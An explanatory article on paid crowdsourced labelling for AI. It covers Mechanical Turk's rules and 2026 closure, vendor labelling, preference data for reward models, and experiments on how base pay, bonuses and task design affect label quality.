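# How pay, incentives and task design affect the quality of crowdsourced labels

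## How paid labelling works and what label quality means

Paid labelling means paying people to attach judgments to data, such as what a photograph shows, whether a comment is abusive, or which of two chatbot answers is better. AI developers use these judgments to train and test models. The requester is the person or company that posts the work and pays for it. The work usually comes in small paid units, called microtasks, and the people who do it are mostly strangers to the requester. The requester cannot see how carefully they work, but can choose the pay, any bonus, who may take the job, the training and the wording of the question. Researchers have run controlled experiments on these choices since the late 2000s.

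Most of those experiments took place on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for microtasks that opened in 2005 and closed permanently on 30 September 2026. Its rules governed who saw a job, who took it and what happened to workers who gave bad answers, so the results are hard to interpret without knowing those rules.

### One microtask from posting to payment

Mechanical Turk called its microtasks HITs (Human Intelligence Tasks). A HIT might pay five cents for judging whether a product review was positive. HITs appeared in a public list with their titles, descriptions, rewards and time limits. Many workers previewed a task before accepting it, and Amazon's guide to the marketplace warned requesters that workers would skip a job if the reward looked too low for the effort. Accepting a HIT started a timer, and if time ran out, the HIT became available to other workers. Workers could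 return a HIT they found too hard, and according to Amazon's *FAQs*, this did not affect their rating.

After a worker submitted an answer, the requester had up to 30 days to approve or reject it. If the requester did neither, the answer was approved automatically after a delay the requester had chosen. The worker received the five cents if the answer was approved and nothing if it was rejected. Amazon's *Participation Agreement* required requesters to have "good cause" to reject work, but Amazon treated workers as independent contractors and itself as merely a venue, and would not settle disputes. Amazon's *Approving and rejecting work* advised requesters to reject work only when a worker had plainly made no effort, and never because unclear instructions had misled someone. Requesters could be harsher in practice. *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (Kauffman,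 2026) lists mass rejections of completed work among the problems that workers brought to Turkopticon, the advocacy group where Kauffman was an organiser.

A requester could also pay a worker a bonus, separately from the reward. According to Amazon's *SendBonus* documentation, the requester had to give a written reason and pay Amazon a fee on top of the bonus. Bonuses were at the requester's discretion, so a worker who read "ten cents extra for accurate answers" had to trust the requester to pay it.

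Each approval or rejection counted towards the worker's approval rating, which Amazon's *QualificationRequirement* page defined as the percentage of submitted assignments that requesters had approved. Requesters used the rating to decide who could take a job, and Amazon's *Selecting eligible workers* gave a minimum of 95% as an example. A new worker's rating showed as 100% until the hundredth assignment, so many requesters also required a minimum number of approved tasks. *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing* (2021) found recommended minimums of 1,000, 5,000 and even 10,000. For an extra fee, a requester could restrict a job to Masters, workers whom Amazon selected using statistical models of their record. A rejection could exclude a worker from later jobs and so cost far more than five cents, which made it a hidden incentive even in experiments that offered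 no bonus.

### Vendors, and the end of Mechanical Turk

AI developers now get much of their labelling through vendors, companies that recruit, manage and pay workers for them. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) describes a typical division of labour. The vendor recruited and trained the workers, paid them market rates for their own countries, ran the project on its own platform and checked quality. The researchers supplied written guidelines and interface mock-ups, and answered questions. A requester who buys labels this way may have little say over wages. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites press reports of vendors that bill clients far more than the workers receive.

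The distinction between marketplace and vendor is blurry. Silva counted at least 30 intermediaries that supply Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia in *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, a study for the Dutch research group SOMO. Some are outsourcing firms that typically employ or contract their workers. Others are crowdwork platforms, where many people take work by the task or project. Silva classes Scale AI as a platform, but it also recruits and manages teams for particular clients. Anthropic's disclosures, traced in *Decoding Alignment* (2025), illustrate the general shift towards managed workers. For a 2022 dataset, the company mainly hired American Mechanical Turk workers with the Masters qualification, and later people from the freelancing site Upwork. For Claude 3 in 2024, it described "data work platforms" that engage and manage the workers.

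Amazon stopped accepting new Mechanical Turk customers on 30 July 2026 and announced the closure in late August, giving existing users about a month's notice. Amazon's *Closure FAQs* (2026) gave requesters until 30 October to approve or reject outstanding work and to pay bonuses. Amazon gave no reason beyond an unspecified "assessment", according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026). Amazon claimed in its documentation to have more than 500,000 workers in 190 countries, but never said how many were still active. Researchers can no longer repeat the classic Mechanical Turk experiments on the original platform, so any replication has to use a different pool of workers, under different rules about rejection and reputation.

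### Preference comparisons and reward models

A preference comparison is a judgment of which of two model answers to the same prompt is better. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of over 40,000 such comparisons, released by the chipmaker NVIDIA. Workers read a conversation and two possible replies, then either chose one of six grades from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", with no option for a tie, or marked both replies as invalid. Three to five people judged each pair, and each wrote a sentence or two of justification. Developers use such data to train a reward model, which gives every answer a numerical score. They usually use the Bradley-Terry model, explained in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), in which the probability that a person prefers answer A, with score a, to answer B, with score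 b, is 1/(1 + e^(b − a)). This probability is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when A leads by one point and 88% when A leads by two. Training adjusts the scores to make the workers' actual choices as probable as possible. The developer can then train the language model to write answers that score well.

### What "quality" can mean

The oldest measure is accuracy on known answers. The requester mixes in gold questions, whose answers are already settled, and counts how many the worker gets right. This suits transcription or counting better than preferences. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Humans Help LLMs* that two workers may legitimately prefer different answers, in which case there is no true label to check against. A requester can still write gold comparisons with an obvious winner, such as a reply in the right language against one in the wrong language, but a good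 score on these easy items reveals little about how a worker handles close calls.

Comparing a worker's labels with an expert's is a poor test of attention on close calls. Suppose 60% of people would prefer answer A, and the worker and the expert both come from that population. A fully attentive worker will agree with the expert 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), while a worker who clicks at random will agree 50% of the time. Liu and colleagues estimated how many labels an expert would have to check to tell a fully attentive worker from a partly attentive one. On three of their four real preference datasets, the expert would have to check between 100 and 500 labels per worker, even on generous assumptions. The number was much smaller on the fourth, where most pairs had a clear winner. They remark that if a worker produces 1,000 labels a week, the company might as well hire the experts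 to do the labelling.

Measuring agreement between workers doesn't require an expert. The usual statistic is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, so 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.89, using a version that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. But they first kept only the three most similar judgments on each pair, then discarded pairs where even those three differed by more than two points on the scale. The 0.89 therefore overstates how much two people would agree on a new pair. The filtering probably also removed some pairs on which people disagreed for good reasons.

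Workers can also agree for bad reasons. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a labeller may reward a confident tone even when the answer is wrong, and if most workers do so, their agreement will be high. In the NVIDIA data, judgments from Scale AI's workers clustered around "better", while those from a second vendor, Translated, clustered near the middle of the scale. Wang and colleagues suspect that the vendors trained their workers differently, though easier prompts could also explain the difference. Even honest agreement reflects the preferences of a particular group. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), pooled comparisons yield a score that depends on whom the developer sampled and how it combined their answers, not a neutral "human preference".

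Liu and colleagues favour measuring workers' consistency, which allows for differences of taste. The requester shows some pairs twice and counts how often the worker gives the same answer. On the 60/40 pair above, an attentive worker with a settled opinion might repeat it 95% of the time, against 50% for the random clicker, and that gap is far easier to detect than 52% against 50%. But workers can be consistent without judging the answers carefully. Someone who always picks the longer answer will score perfectly, and someone who pastes every pair into a chatbot, which Wang and colleagues banned, may score nearly perfectly. A 2023 Swiss study cited by The Next Web put the share of Mechanical Turk workers using AI for their tasks at up to 46%.

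### Selection, effort and understanding

However quality is measured, a scheme can improve labels only by changing who takes the job, how hard they try, or how well they understand it. A change in quality that comes from who takes the job is called a selection effect. Effort is the attention and time a worker puts into a label, and researchers usually estimate it from time spent. Understanding covers the subject as well as the instructions, since even a careful worker can't grade answers in Korean without being able to read Korean.

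Suppose a requester posts the product-review task twice, once at five cents and once at ten, and the ten-cent labels turn out more accurate. Workers saw the reward before they accepted, so the higher pay may have attracted more skilled people, or it may have made the same sort of people try harder. The requester can't tell which from this comparison. The comparison could also hide a real effect of pay on effort, if ten cents made most people more careful but also attracted many who rushed through as many HITs as they could. A requester who only wants good labels this week may not mind, but the cause matters a great deal to one considering a raise for an existing team, because a gain that came entirely from attracting different workers will not recur there.

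Assigning pay at random after workers accept a job keeps the pay rate from affecting who signs up. Everyone accepts the same job at the same advertised rate, and a random draw then decides who gets five cents and who gets ten. The two groups differ only by chance, so a reliable gap in accuracy must come from the effect of pay on people who had already joined. However, workers can still leave after learning their rate. Mechanical Turk workers could return a HIT without harming their rating, and those who drew five cents had more reason to do so, which is why a good experiment reports how many people dropped out of each group. Researchers can also recruit workers beforehand, perhaps through a short survey, then assign the rates at random and see exactly who failed to turn up at each rate.

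These designs still do not separate effort from understanding, since better pay may lead workers to study the instructions. Quizzing workers on the instructions, or training a random half of them, helps to tell the two apart. To measure selection, a researcher can advertise different rates to random groups and then pay the higher rate to everyone who accepts. Because everyone is then paid the same for the work, any difference in label quality between the groups mostly reflects who accepted.

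### A model of the worker

A small model keeps effort and understanding apart on paper. With probability t the worker attends to an item and picks the better answer with probability p. Otherwise the worker flips a coin. Accuracy is then

tp + (1 − t)/2.

Suppose a worker pays attention to 80% of items, labels 90% of those correctly, and guesses at random between two labels on the rest. The worker's accuracy is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2/2, or 0.82. Liu and colleagues also assume that workers either pay attention or guess at random, but in their model an attentive worker expresses one of the preferences found in the population, and neither answer is better than the other.

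| Situation | t | p | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.82 |
| Full attention | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| Perfect judgment | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.90 |
| Close call | 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Close call, full attention | 1.0 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Misread instructions | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.34 |
| Misread instructions, full attention | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.30 |

From the starting point, either full attention or perfect judgment would raise accuracy to 0.90. A requester can try to raise attention (t) with bonuses, spot checks and shorter sessions, but improving judgment (p) takes clearer instructions, training, an easier question or workers who know the subject. When the question is a close call, full attention raises accuracy by only one percentage point. If workers have misread the instructions so badly that attentive ones usually choose the wrong answer, a bonus for effort makes the labels worse.

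A requester can't tell from accuracy alone whether to improve t or p. A worker who tries on every item (t = 1) and gets 82% of them right (p = 0.82) has the same accuracy as one who tries on 64% of items (t = 0.64), gets all of those right (p = 1), and guesses between two labels on the rest. Repeating items can help distinguish the two. If the first worker's mistakes come from a fixed misreading, that worker will give the same answer each time, while the second will repeat only about 70% of answers because some are random guesses.

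Random errors and shared misreadings also affect a reward model differently. Suppose attentive people prefer answer A to answer B 90% of the time, which corresponds to a Bradley-Terry lead of about 2.2 points. If a fifth of the labels are coin flips, the share choosing A falls to 82% and the lead to about 1.5. The reward model still ranks A first, but by a smaller margin, whereas a misreading shared by many labellers can make it rank B first.

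Collecting more labels per item reduces random error. If three workers are each 82% accurate and make errors independently, their majority vote is 91% accurate. Independence is a strong assumption, however. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* argues that because large AI companies send so much of this work through a few vendors and platforms, workers may make the same errors under the same conditions, and that buying more labels does not cancel such errors. The paper offers this as a hypothesis to audit, since developers publish too little about how they assign the work for outsiders to measure the effect.

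## Base pay: what a higher rate buys

Base pay is the amount a worker earns for completing accepted work, whatever its quality. On Mechanical Turk, raising it usually got requesters their labels sooner and more labels from each worker. The evidence on whether it also makes labels more accurate is mixed, and the best-known experiments found no improvement.

### Speed and volume

A worker's reservation wage is the lowest pay they will accept for a job. If a task pays less than most workers' reservation wages, few people accept it and the batch fills slowly. In 2011, Buhrmester, Kwang and Gosling gave psychological questionnaires to Mechanical Turk workers at several pay rates. Recruitment took longer when they offered less, according to *The Hidden Cost of Using Amazon Mechanical Turk for Research* (2021).

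In *The Labor Economics of Paid Crowdsourcing* (2010), Horton and Chilton estimated reservation wages by paying less for each successive task and observing when workers stopped. If a task takes one minute, a worker who accepts three cents but refuses two has a reservation wage between $1.20 and $1.80 an hour. The median in their sample was $1.38 an hour.

The idea that each worker has a fixed minimum wage in mind fitted the data only partly. Workers clearly responded to pay per task, but they hardly reacted when tasks took longer, which should matter just as much to someone tracking an hourly wage. The estimated reservation wages also varied a good deal with the pay on offer, and a true minimum would not. Some workers were apparently aiming for a total sum instead. Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) note in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* that many of Horton and Chilton's workers aimed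 for round amounts, such as multiples of five cents. Someone who wants to make 25 cents will do 25 tasks at one cent each but only five at five cents, so a raise gets less work out of that person.

Target earners were a noticeable minority, but too few to reverse the general pattern. *The Online Laboratory* (2010), a paper on running economics experiments over the internet, describes one study in which unexplained wage cuts reduced output. Output did not change when the experimenters gave workers a reason for the cut. So the amount of work people do depends partly on the rate and partly on how they interpret it.

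### Mason and Watts: more work, but not better work

In 2009, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts, then at Yahoo Research, published two Mechanical Turk experiments that shaped much of the later debate. In the first, workers sorted shuffled traffic-camera pictures into chronological order. The pictures were taken two seconds apart, and Watts said in a lecture that the task was quite hard when traffic was moving slowly (reported in *The "Dark Matter" of Social Interaction*, The Pennsylvania Gazette). Mason and Watts assigned each worker one of three pay rates, between one and ten cents a task, and one of three difficulty levels.

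In the first experiment, the number of tasks workers did rose roughly linearly with pay, but better-paid workers were no more accurate at ordering items. In the second, workers searched for words in a jumble of letters. They did more puzzles when they were paid per task than when they earned nothing, but among paid workers the size of the payment affected neither how many puzzles they did nor how well they did them.

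The experimenters chose each worker's rate, so the rate did not affect who signed up. Workers still decided when to stop, which can distort an average taken over all the completed tasks. Suppose one worker is 90% accurate, another is 70% accurate, and each does ten tasks, for an average of 80%. If higher pay leads the weaker worker to do thirty tasks while the other still does ten, the average falls to 75% although neither has become less careful. In his lecture, Watts described a similar effect among people who were already doing badly, who produced a larger volume of mediocre work when they were paid more.

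Mason and Watts used anchoring, the tendency to judge an amount by the first figure one sees, to explain why higher pay did not improve accuracy. After the task, they asked workers what fair pay would be. Workers at every rate named more than they had earned, and those paid more named higher amounts. By this account, workers paid ten cents thought their work was worth more than workers paid one cent did, so they did not feel generously treated and had no particular reason to try harder. The survey fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because workers gave their opinions after the task and the experiment did not manipulate those opinions separately from pay.

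A simpler explanation is that workers paid by the task lose money by taking care. A worker who spends 30 seconds on each item completes 120 an hour, but only 90 if they spend ten more seconds checking each one. The extra care costs the worker 30 cents an hour at one cent an item, and three dollars an hour at ten cents. Raising a flat rate per item therefore increases the cost of being careful, unless something else, such as the fear of rejection, offsets it. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) makes the general point that payment by the task can reward rushing, and presents hourly pay as an alternative. But vendors that pay by the hour may also set productivity quotas, as call centres do, which bring back the pressure to hurry.

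The form of payment made more difference than the amount. Mason and Watts compared a piece rate, which pays for each unit of work, with a quota, which pays only for a completed set. They got better work for less money from the quota than from an equivalent piece rate. If a puzzle hides ten words and both schemes offer ten cents for finding all of them, a worker on the piece rate can find the seven easiest words, collect seven cents and move on. A worker on the quota earns nothing for those seven words until finding the other three.

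The saving can come partly at the workers' expense, because under a quota they aren't paid for unfinished sets. It also depends on the requester being able to recognise a finished set. A word puzzle contains a definite number of words, so a worker who finishes it has almost certainly done it well. But a worker with a quota of fifty preference comparisons can finish by clicking at random fifty times, and paying only for complete sets wouldn't prevent this.

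### Why other studies disagree

Buhrmester and colleagues also found similar data quality at every rate they offered. But the people at each rate had chosen to accept that offer, so the study, unlike Mason and Watts's, cannot separate pay's effect on who takes part from its effect on how hard they work. The result still suggests that researchers who can wait can pay low rates for questionnaire data without lowering its quality.

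The effect of higher pay also depends on the type of work. Researchers usually judge the quality of a personality questionnaire by its reliability, such as whether people give the same answers when they take it again. Most people can describe themselves consistently without much effort, which leaves little for higher pay to improve. *Pay Rates and Subject Performance in Social Science Experiments* lists several studies in which pay improved behaviour, and points out that all of them used work that researchers could check against objective criteria. Much social science research and many preference comparisons can't be checked this way. But pay doesn't always improve checkable work either, since Mason and Watts could check theirs and found no effect on quality.

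*The Hidden Cost of Using Amazon Mechanical Turk for Research* concludes that most studies found no link between pay and quality. It quotes Litman, Robinson and Rosenzweig's 2015 statement that rates have "virtually no detectable influence on data quality". But Litman and colleagues studied workers in both the United States and India, and pay did affect quality among the Indian workers. The researchers behind *The Hidden Cost* also seem not to have relied entirely on the null results, since they paid their own participants more than $22 an hour to rule out low pay as an explanation for any lack of motivation.

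Other experiments did find an effect. *DialCrowd 2.0* (Huynh, Chiang and colleagues, 2022), a paper on a toolkit for requesters, cites two of them. Aker and colleagues (2012) found that higher pay significantly improved quality on tasks with objective answers, and Feng and colleagues (2009) reported that quality rose with pay up to a certain amount and then began to fall. *Crowd IQ*, which tested groups of Mechanical Turk workers on an intelligence questionnaire, also found that paying too little or too much hurt performance. Ho and colleagues found that a higher guaranteed payment improved proofreading, even though workers learned of it only after accepting the job.

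If quality rises and then falls as pay increases, some of the disagreement could come from the rates each team chose. For example, if accuracy on a task peaks at ten cents, an experimenter who compares five cents with ten will report that higher pay helps, one who compares ten with twenty will report that it hurts, and one who compares five with twenty may find no difference. This explanation is possible but not established. The tasks differed as much as the rates did, and a cent for ordering pictures isn't comparable with a cent for an intelligence test.

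A fall in label quality at high rates could also have two causes with different remedies. High pay may attract people who take any lucrative task and do it carelessly, and screening could reduce their number. It may also make ordinary workers hurry. Assigning rates only after workers have accepted the job would help to distinguish the two causes.

### What workers said they would accept

Huang, Fleisig and Klein (2023), in *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*, asked American workers on Mechanical Turk about pay. They collected 207 responses and discarded 59 as spam or incomplete. The lowest rate respondents would accept for a task averaged $13.72 an hour, with a median of $12. Nearly two-thirds said they chose their minimum because they wanted to earn about what they could make elsewhere.

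These figures are around nine times Horton and Chilton's $1.38, but Horton and Chilton observed when people stopped working, whereas Huang and colleagues asked people to state a minimum. Respondents could name a higher one without losing anything. The 2023 sample was also entirely American and came from the first people to take a survey that paid about $15 an hour. Prices and wages had risen between the studies. The survey is probably a better guide to what workers considered acceptable than to the lowest rate that would eventually have filled a batch.

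Huang and colleagues also warn against paying far above the minimum wage, which they say lowers the quality of responses. One worker told them that extremely high rates cause rushing, because everyone tries to complete as many items as possible before the batch runs out. This explanation makes sense because, when a thousand well-paid items are open to all, workers lose income on every item someone else takes, and the fastest worker gets the largest share. Spammers make the rushing worse, since careful workers have to speed up to get any of the work.

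This is weak evidence for a ceiling on pay, though. It rests on workers' comments and an earlier anecdote in which paying a dollar for a very short task encouraged cheating. Huang and colleagues did not measure accuracy at different rates. The problem they describe comes at least as much from the shared pool of work as from the rate. A requester who gave each worker a fixed number of items could pay the same high rate without making workers race each other for them.

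The survey also offers some support for higher pay. About half of respondents (49.3%) said a higher normal payment would increase their effort, and 73% said the same of a bonus. Workers have an obvious interest in saying so, and workers in Mason and Watts's experiments did not behave that way. Still, Huang and colleagues recommend paying roughly $15 an hour and spending any remaining budget on bonuses, and that rate is at least above the one at which most of the surveyed workers said they would refuse the task.

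### What workers earned

Hara and colleagues (2018) put Mechanical Turk workers' mean earnings at $3.13 an hour. Huang and colleagues cite a median of $1.77 from the same research, and report that 95% of workers earned less than the minimum wage where they lived. However, Huynh, Bigham and Eskenazi (2021) point out in *A Survey of NLP-Related Crowdsourcing HITs* that the average requester in Hara and colleagues' data paid $11.58 an hour.

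Both averages can be right, because the requesters who paid least posted most of the work. Suppose nine requesters each post one hour of work at $12 an hour, and a tenth posts 91 hours at $2. The average rate is $11 an hour across requesters but $2.90 across hours of work. A researcher who checked what colleagues were paying could easily have concluded that wages on the platform were decent.

Huynh, Bigham and Eskenazi surveyed language and speech tasks during the last week of August 2021. One of them registered as a new worker, recorded the tasks on offer each day, and looked up what other workers had reported about those tasks on TurkerView, a review site. Of the 54 tasks with pay information, 24 paid less than the federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, nine paid between $7.25 and $10, and 21 paid more than $10. The sample probably overrepresents poorly paid work, since the best tasks may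 have been taken within minutes, before the daily check.

A requester who intends to pay a given hourly wage can miss it by misjudging how long the task takes. Huang and colleagues cite a 2019 finding that workers overestimate their working time by 38%. A requester who relies on workers' reports would therefore overpay, counting a ten-minute task as almost fourteen minutes. At $15 an hour, the payment would be $3.45 instead of $2.50.

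### The case for a fair wage

Researchers often conflate the claim that requesters owe workers a decent wage with the claim that a decent wage produces better labels. Huynh, Bigham and Eskenazi do so when they argue that a worker who needs rent money will take badly paid tasks and skim the instructions to earn more per hour. That may well happen, but they did not measure it, and experiments on flat pay offer mixed support for it.

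The ethical case for higher pay does not depend on whether it improves label quality. *Payment on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, a template letter to researchers who underpay, cites guidelines in which workers describe themselves as a labour force rather than as volunteers filling in a survey. The guidelines count anything below the federal minimum wage as underpayment. Turkopticon's *Fair payment* acknowledges that minimum-wage law does not cover self-employed workers, but treats the minimum wage as a common benchmark of fairness. It adds that researchers who say they cannot afford fair pay should consider the alternatives, since other ways of recruiting participants often cost more than Mechanical Turk would at a fair rate.

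Low pay may harm workers, because most do these tasks at least partly for money. *Ethics and Tactics* cites a February 2009 survey of 878 workers in which 91% mentioned wanting to make money and 42% mentioned passing the time. In a survey of 1,000 workers a year later, 25% of the Indian respondents and 13% of the Americans said Mechanical Turk was their main source of income.

Perceived fairness may also affect people's motivation and how they work, but we need experiments to find out whether it does. If Mason and Watts were right that workers paid one cent order pictures as accurately as workers paid ten cents, the requester gets the same quality for a tenth of the price per task. That saving is a reason to expect low wages on an open marketplace, but it has no bearing on whether one cent is fair pay.

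## Bonuses for accurate work: the conflicting experiments

Experiments on Mechanical Turk between 2011 and 2015 had conflicting results on whether performance-contingent bonuses improve labels. These bonuses are extra pay that depends on a measure of the quality of the work. They should correct the main weakness of a flat rate per item, which is that workers lose money by slowing down to check their answers. The results conflict partly because "bonus" covers several payment rules, which reward different things.

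### What each payment rule rewards

Economists compare payment rules by how much more a worker earns for a little more effort, such as spending ten more minutes to label 84 of 100 images correctly instead of 78.

If the requester pays two cents per correct answer, the worker earns 12 cents for the ten minutes. Every item counts, so strong and weak workers both have a reason to improve. But the requester also pays for lucky guesses, so someone who flips a coin on 100 yes-or-no questions will earn about a dollar.

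A threshold bonus is a fixed sum for reaching a set standard. If a requester offers $1.60 for 80 correct answers, a worker who needs ten more minutes to reach 80 earns the whole $1.60 for that extra time. The same worker would earn nothing for the extra time if the standard were 75, which they have already met, or 90, which they can't reach in ten minutes.

A penalty of two cents per error gives this worker the same 12 cents as a reward of two cents per correct answer. Total pay can also be identical, since six cents cut to three for a mistake is the same as three cents plus three more for a correct answer. The wording may still matter, because people tend to dislike losing money more than they like gaining it. *What Motivates Effort?*, which reports an experiment with 18 ways of motivating people, found a slightly larger response to an incentive framed as a loss.

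A prize for the best worker rewards extra effort only if the effort changes who wins. Someone with 84 correct answers has good reason to continue if the leader has 85, and hardly any if the leader has 97. In a large crowd, most people have little chance of winning and may ignore the prize.

All of these rules depend on what the requester measures. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026), a guide to paying participants in studies of how people make decisions with AI, notes that "performance" can mean accuracy or speed and advises researchers to choose a measure that reflects the task's real goal.

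### Adding a bonus to a flat rate

*Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) compared fourteen financial and social schemes on one Mechanical Turk task, answering questions about a website's content. The control group averaged 2.08 correct answers. Most schemes made little difference, but two raised the average by almost half an answer, or more than a fifth. One was named after the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule that uses people's predictions of how others will answer. The other punished workers for disagreeing with other workers. Indian workers did worse than American ones under every scheme.

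Shaw and colleagues point out that both successful schemes made workers think about other people's answers while money was at stake, but that can't be the whole explanation. As Ho and colleagues describe the experiment, four of the schemes paid for performance. Each described the pay as either a reward or a punishment, and based it on either accuracy or agreement with others. Of these four, only the punishment for disagreement did reliably better than the control, although a reward for agreement also makes workers think about their peers. Some luck may have been involved too. If none of fourteen schemes worked, independent tests at the usual 5% level would still produce at least one apparent success about half the time.

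The bonus was also tiny, at about $0.03 on base pay of $0.30. If working carefully raised a worker's chance of getting it by 20 percentage points, that added 0.6 cents to their expected pay. Ho and colleagues suggest that such a small bonus may not have been worth the effort, or may have weakened people's willingness to do the task well for its own sake. *What Motivates Effort?* provides some evidence against the second explanation, since it found no sign that a very low piece rate discouraged people from working. Either way, Ho and colleagues' experiment is weaker evidence about larger bonuses.

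In the same year, Christopher Harris found much larger effects with more money at stake. Harris asked Mechanical Turk workers to rate how well 48 résumés fitted three management jobs, on a five-point scale, and measured accuracy against the ratings of a hiring director with 14 years' experience. Each pay scheme started with 100 workers and a base rate of six cents a rating. Harris offered one group six cents more for each rating that matched the director's, and told another that their pay would be cut to three cents for each one that didn't. A third group had a mixture of the two.

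Harris counted a rating of four or five as accepting the candidate. Workers on the flat rate accepted only 32% of the candidates the expert accepted, compared with 54% under the bonus and 48% under the penalty. The expert agreed with 47% of the flat-rate workers' acceptances, compared with 76% under the bonus and 65% under the penalty. Workers on all three schemes that tied pay to performance spent much longer on each résumé, which suggests that they were trying harder.

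The bonus seems to have produced more agreement with the expert than the penalty did, but a matching rating was worth six extra cents under the bonus and only three under the penalty. Harris also ran a version in which workers marked each résumé as relevant or not, and a match was worth three cents under both schemes. The bonus still did better, though workers could earn nine cents a rating under the bonus and only six under the penalty. On the five-point scale, workers facing a penalty kept closer to the middle, and those offered a bonus gave more high ratings.

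There are other reasons to doubt that the money alone produced these gains. Each scheme was a separate HIT, so different kinds of workers may have taken each one. Harris also told the workers on contingent pay, but apparently not those on the flat rate, that an expert had already rated every résumé. People who know their answers can be checked may take more care for fear of having their work rejected. Résumés also have no objectively correct rating, so Harris was paying people to predict one director's opinion.

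A later randomized experiment found a much smaller gain. Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023), in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, recruited 307 people on the research platform Prolific to judge whether 100 photographed building entrances were barrier-free for wheelchair users. The base pay was £4.50, and some workers could earn £3 more if at least eight of ten randomly chosen answers were correct. Their accuracy was 80.1%, compared with 78.2% for workers without the offer. The gain was statistically reliable only among workers who had detailed labelling rules, although its size in that group was about the same as overall. Replacing a vague instruction with those rules raised accuracy by more than ten percentage points.

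The £3 bonus offered only a modest reward for a small improvement in accuracy. If errors are independent, improving from 78% to 80% accuracy raises a worker's chance of passing the check from 62% to 68%, which adds about 18 pence to the expected bonus.

### Making the bonus bigger

If bonuses work because of the money at stake, bigger ones should work better. Yin, Chen and Sun (2013), in *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets*, tested this on American Mechanical Turk workers, who did two tasks of the same type in a row. Each task paid one cent, plus a bonus of 4, 8, 16 or 32 cents if the worker's performance reached a set threshold. In one experiment, workers clicked whichever of two buttons was green, and earned the bonus for more than 400 correct clicks in three minutes. In the other, they earned it for finding all five differences between two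 pictures. Yin and colleagues assigned the bonuses at random after workers arrived, and analysed 1,000 workers in each experiment.

When both tasks carried the same bonus, its size had no detectable effect. Workers offered 32 cents did about as well as those offered four, and spent about as long on the pictures. Changing the bonus between the tasks did have an effect. Compared with workers who stayed at four cents, those whose bonus rose from four to 32 improved by 49 more clicks from one task to the next, while those whose bonus fell from 32 to four lost 36. On the pictures, the same rise led workers to find 0.3 more differences, and the same fall led them to find 0.6 fewer.

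Yin and colleagues explain this by anchoring, as Mason and Watts did for flat pay. Four cents may seem fair to a worker who has seen no other offer, but low to one who was just offered 32. A requester would struggle to exploit this for long, because the bonus can't keep rising and any cut makes the work worse. The effect may also be weaker in ordinary work, since the researchers excluded everyone who could not correctly say afterwards whether the bonus had changed.

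The experiment doesn't show that bonuses are useless, because every worker was offered one. The smallest bonus, four cents, was four times the base pay and, as Ho and colleagues point out, may already have been enough to get people's full effort. In the clicking task, many workers also probably could not have earned a bonus of any size, because average scores were well short of the 400-click threshold.

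### Offering bonuses on only some items

Bonuses on a few items can affect work on all the others. In *Monetary Interventions in Crowdsourcing Task Switching*, Yin, Chen and Sun (2014) gave 1,268 Mechanical Turk workers 96 quick items each. Every item showed the name of a colour, often printed in a different colour, such as "red" in blue letters. Workers had to identify either the word or the colour of its letters, and the question switched at regular intervals. Each item paid three cents, and some workers could earn two cents more on selected items by answering correctly within a second.

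Workers who had been offered bonuses answered faster, even on items without a bonus, and their accuracy on those items fell by between 0.7 and two percentage points. With bonuses, accuracy over the whole session fell from 96% to 92% when the question changed every four items, but rose from 90% to 92% when it changed only once, even though just one item in the session carried a bonus.

Two cents can hardly explain better work on 96 items. Yin and colleagues suggest that workers treated the conditions for the bonus as a goal for the whole session. If so, a bonus rule can work partly because workers learn from it what the requester wants. But a rule can also mislead them, and a requester who cared only about accuracy would have gotten worse labels in most of these sessions by adding a time limit.

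Even a bonus that improves the work may not be worth its cost. In *Bonus or Not?* (2015), Yin and Chen gave Mechanical Turk workers nine word-search puzzles at five cents each. On puzzles marked as bonus tasks, workers could double their pay by finding at least nine of the 11 hidden copies of a word. They assumed that a good answer was worth 15 cents to the requester, and compared offering the bonus on every puzzle, on a random half, or on none. Offering no bonuses was best for the requester.

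This result is compatible with bonuses improving quality. A good answer is worth 15 cents to the requester without a bonus but only 10 cents with one, so offering a bonus on every puzzle pays for itself only if it increases the number of good answers by more than half. The threshold is this high because much of the bonus money goes to people who would have done well anyway.

Yin and Chen therefore tried to direct bonuses at the workers who needed them. They used data from 50 earlier workers to build a statistical model in which each worker is in one of two hidden states, with different chances of giving a good answer. After every puzzle, an algorithm re-estimated the worker's state and offered a bonus on the next puzzle if the expected benefit exceeded the cost. The best of three versions left the requester 27% better off than with no bonuses. The other two gained 3% and 13%, gains that could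 have been due to chance.

On average, the best version offered six bonuses to workers who did well on at most half the puzzles, and about half a bonus to everyone else. Yin and Chen warn that giving weaker workers more chances to earn may eventually drive accurate workers away. Workers who figured out the system could also start badly on purpose. A single session of nine puzzles is too short to reveal either problem.

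### Why workers discount a promised bonus

Most of the workers surveyed by Huang and colleagues said a bonus would make them try harder, but some said this was true only if the requester had a good reputation. They worried mainly that the requester might not pay at all. One worker said that regular pay was guaranteed within 30 days, while requesters could pay bonuses whenever they liked, "assuming they even do".

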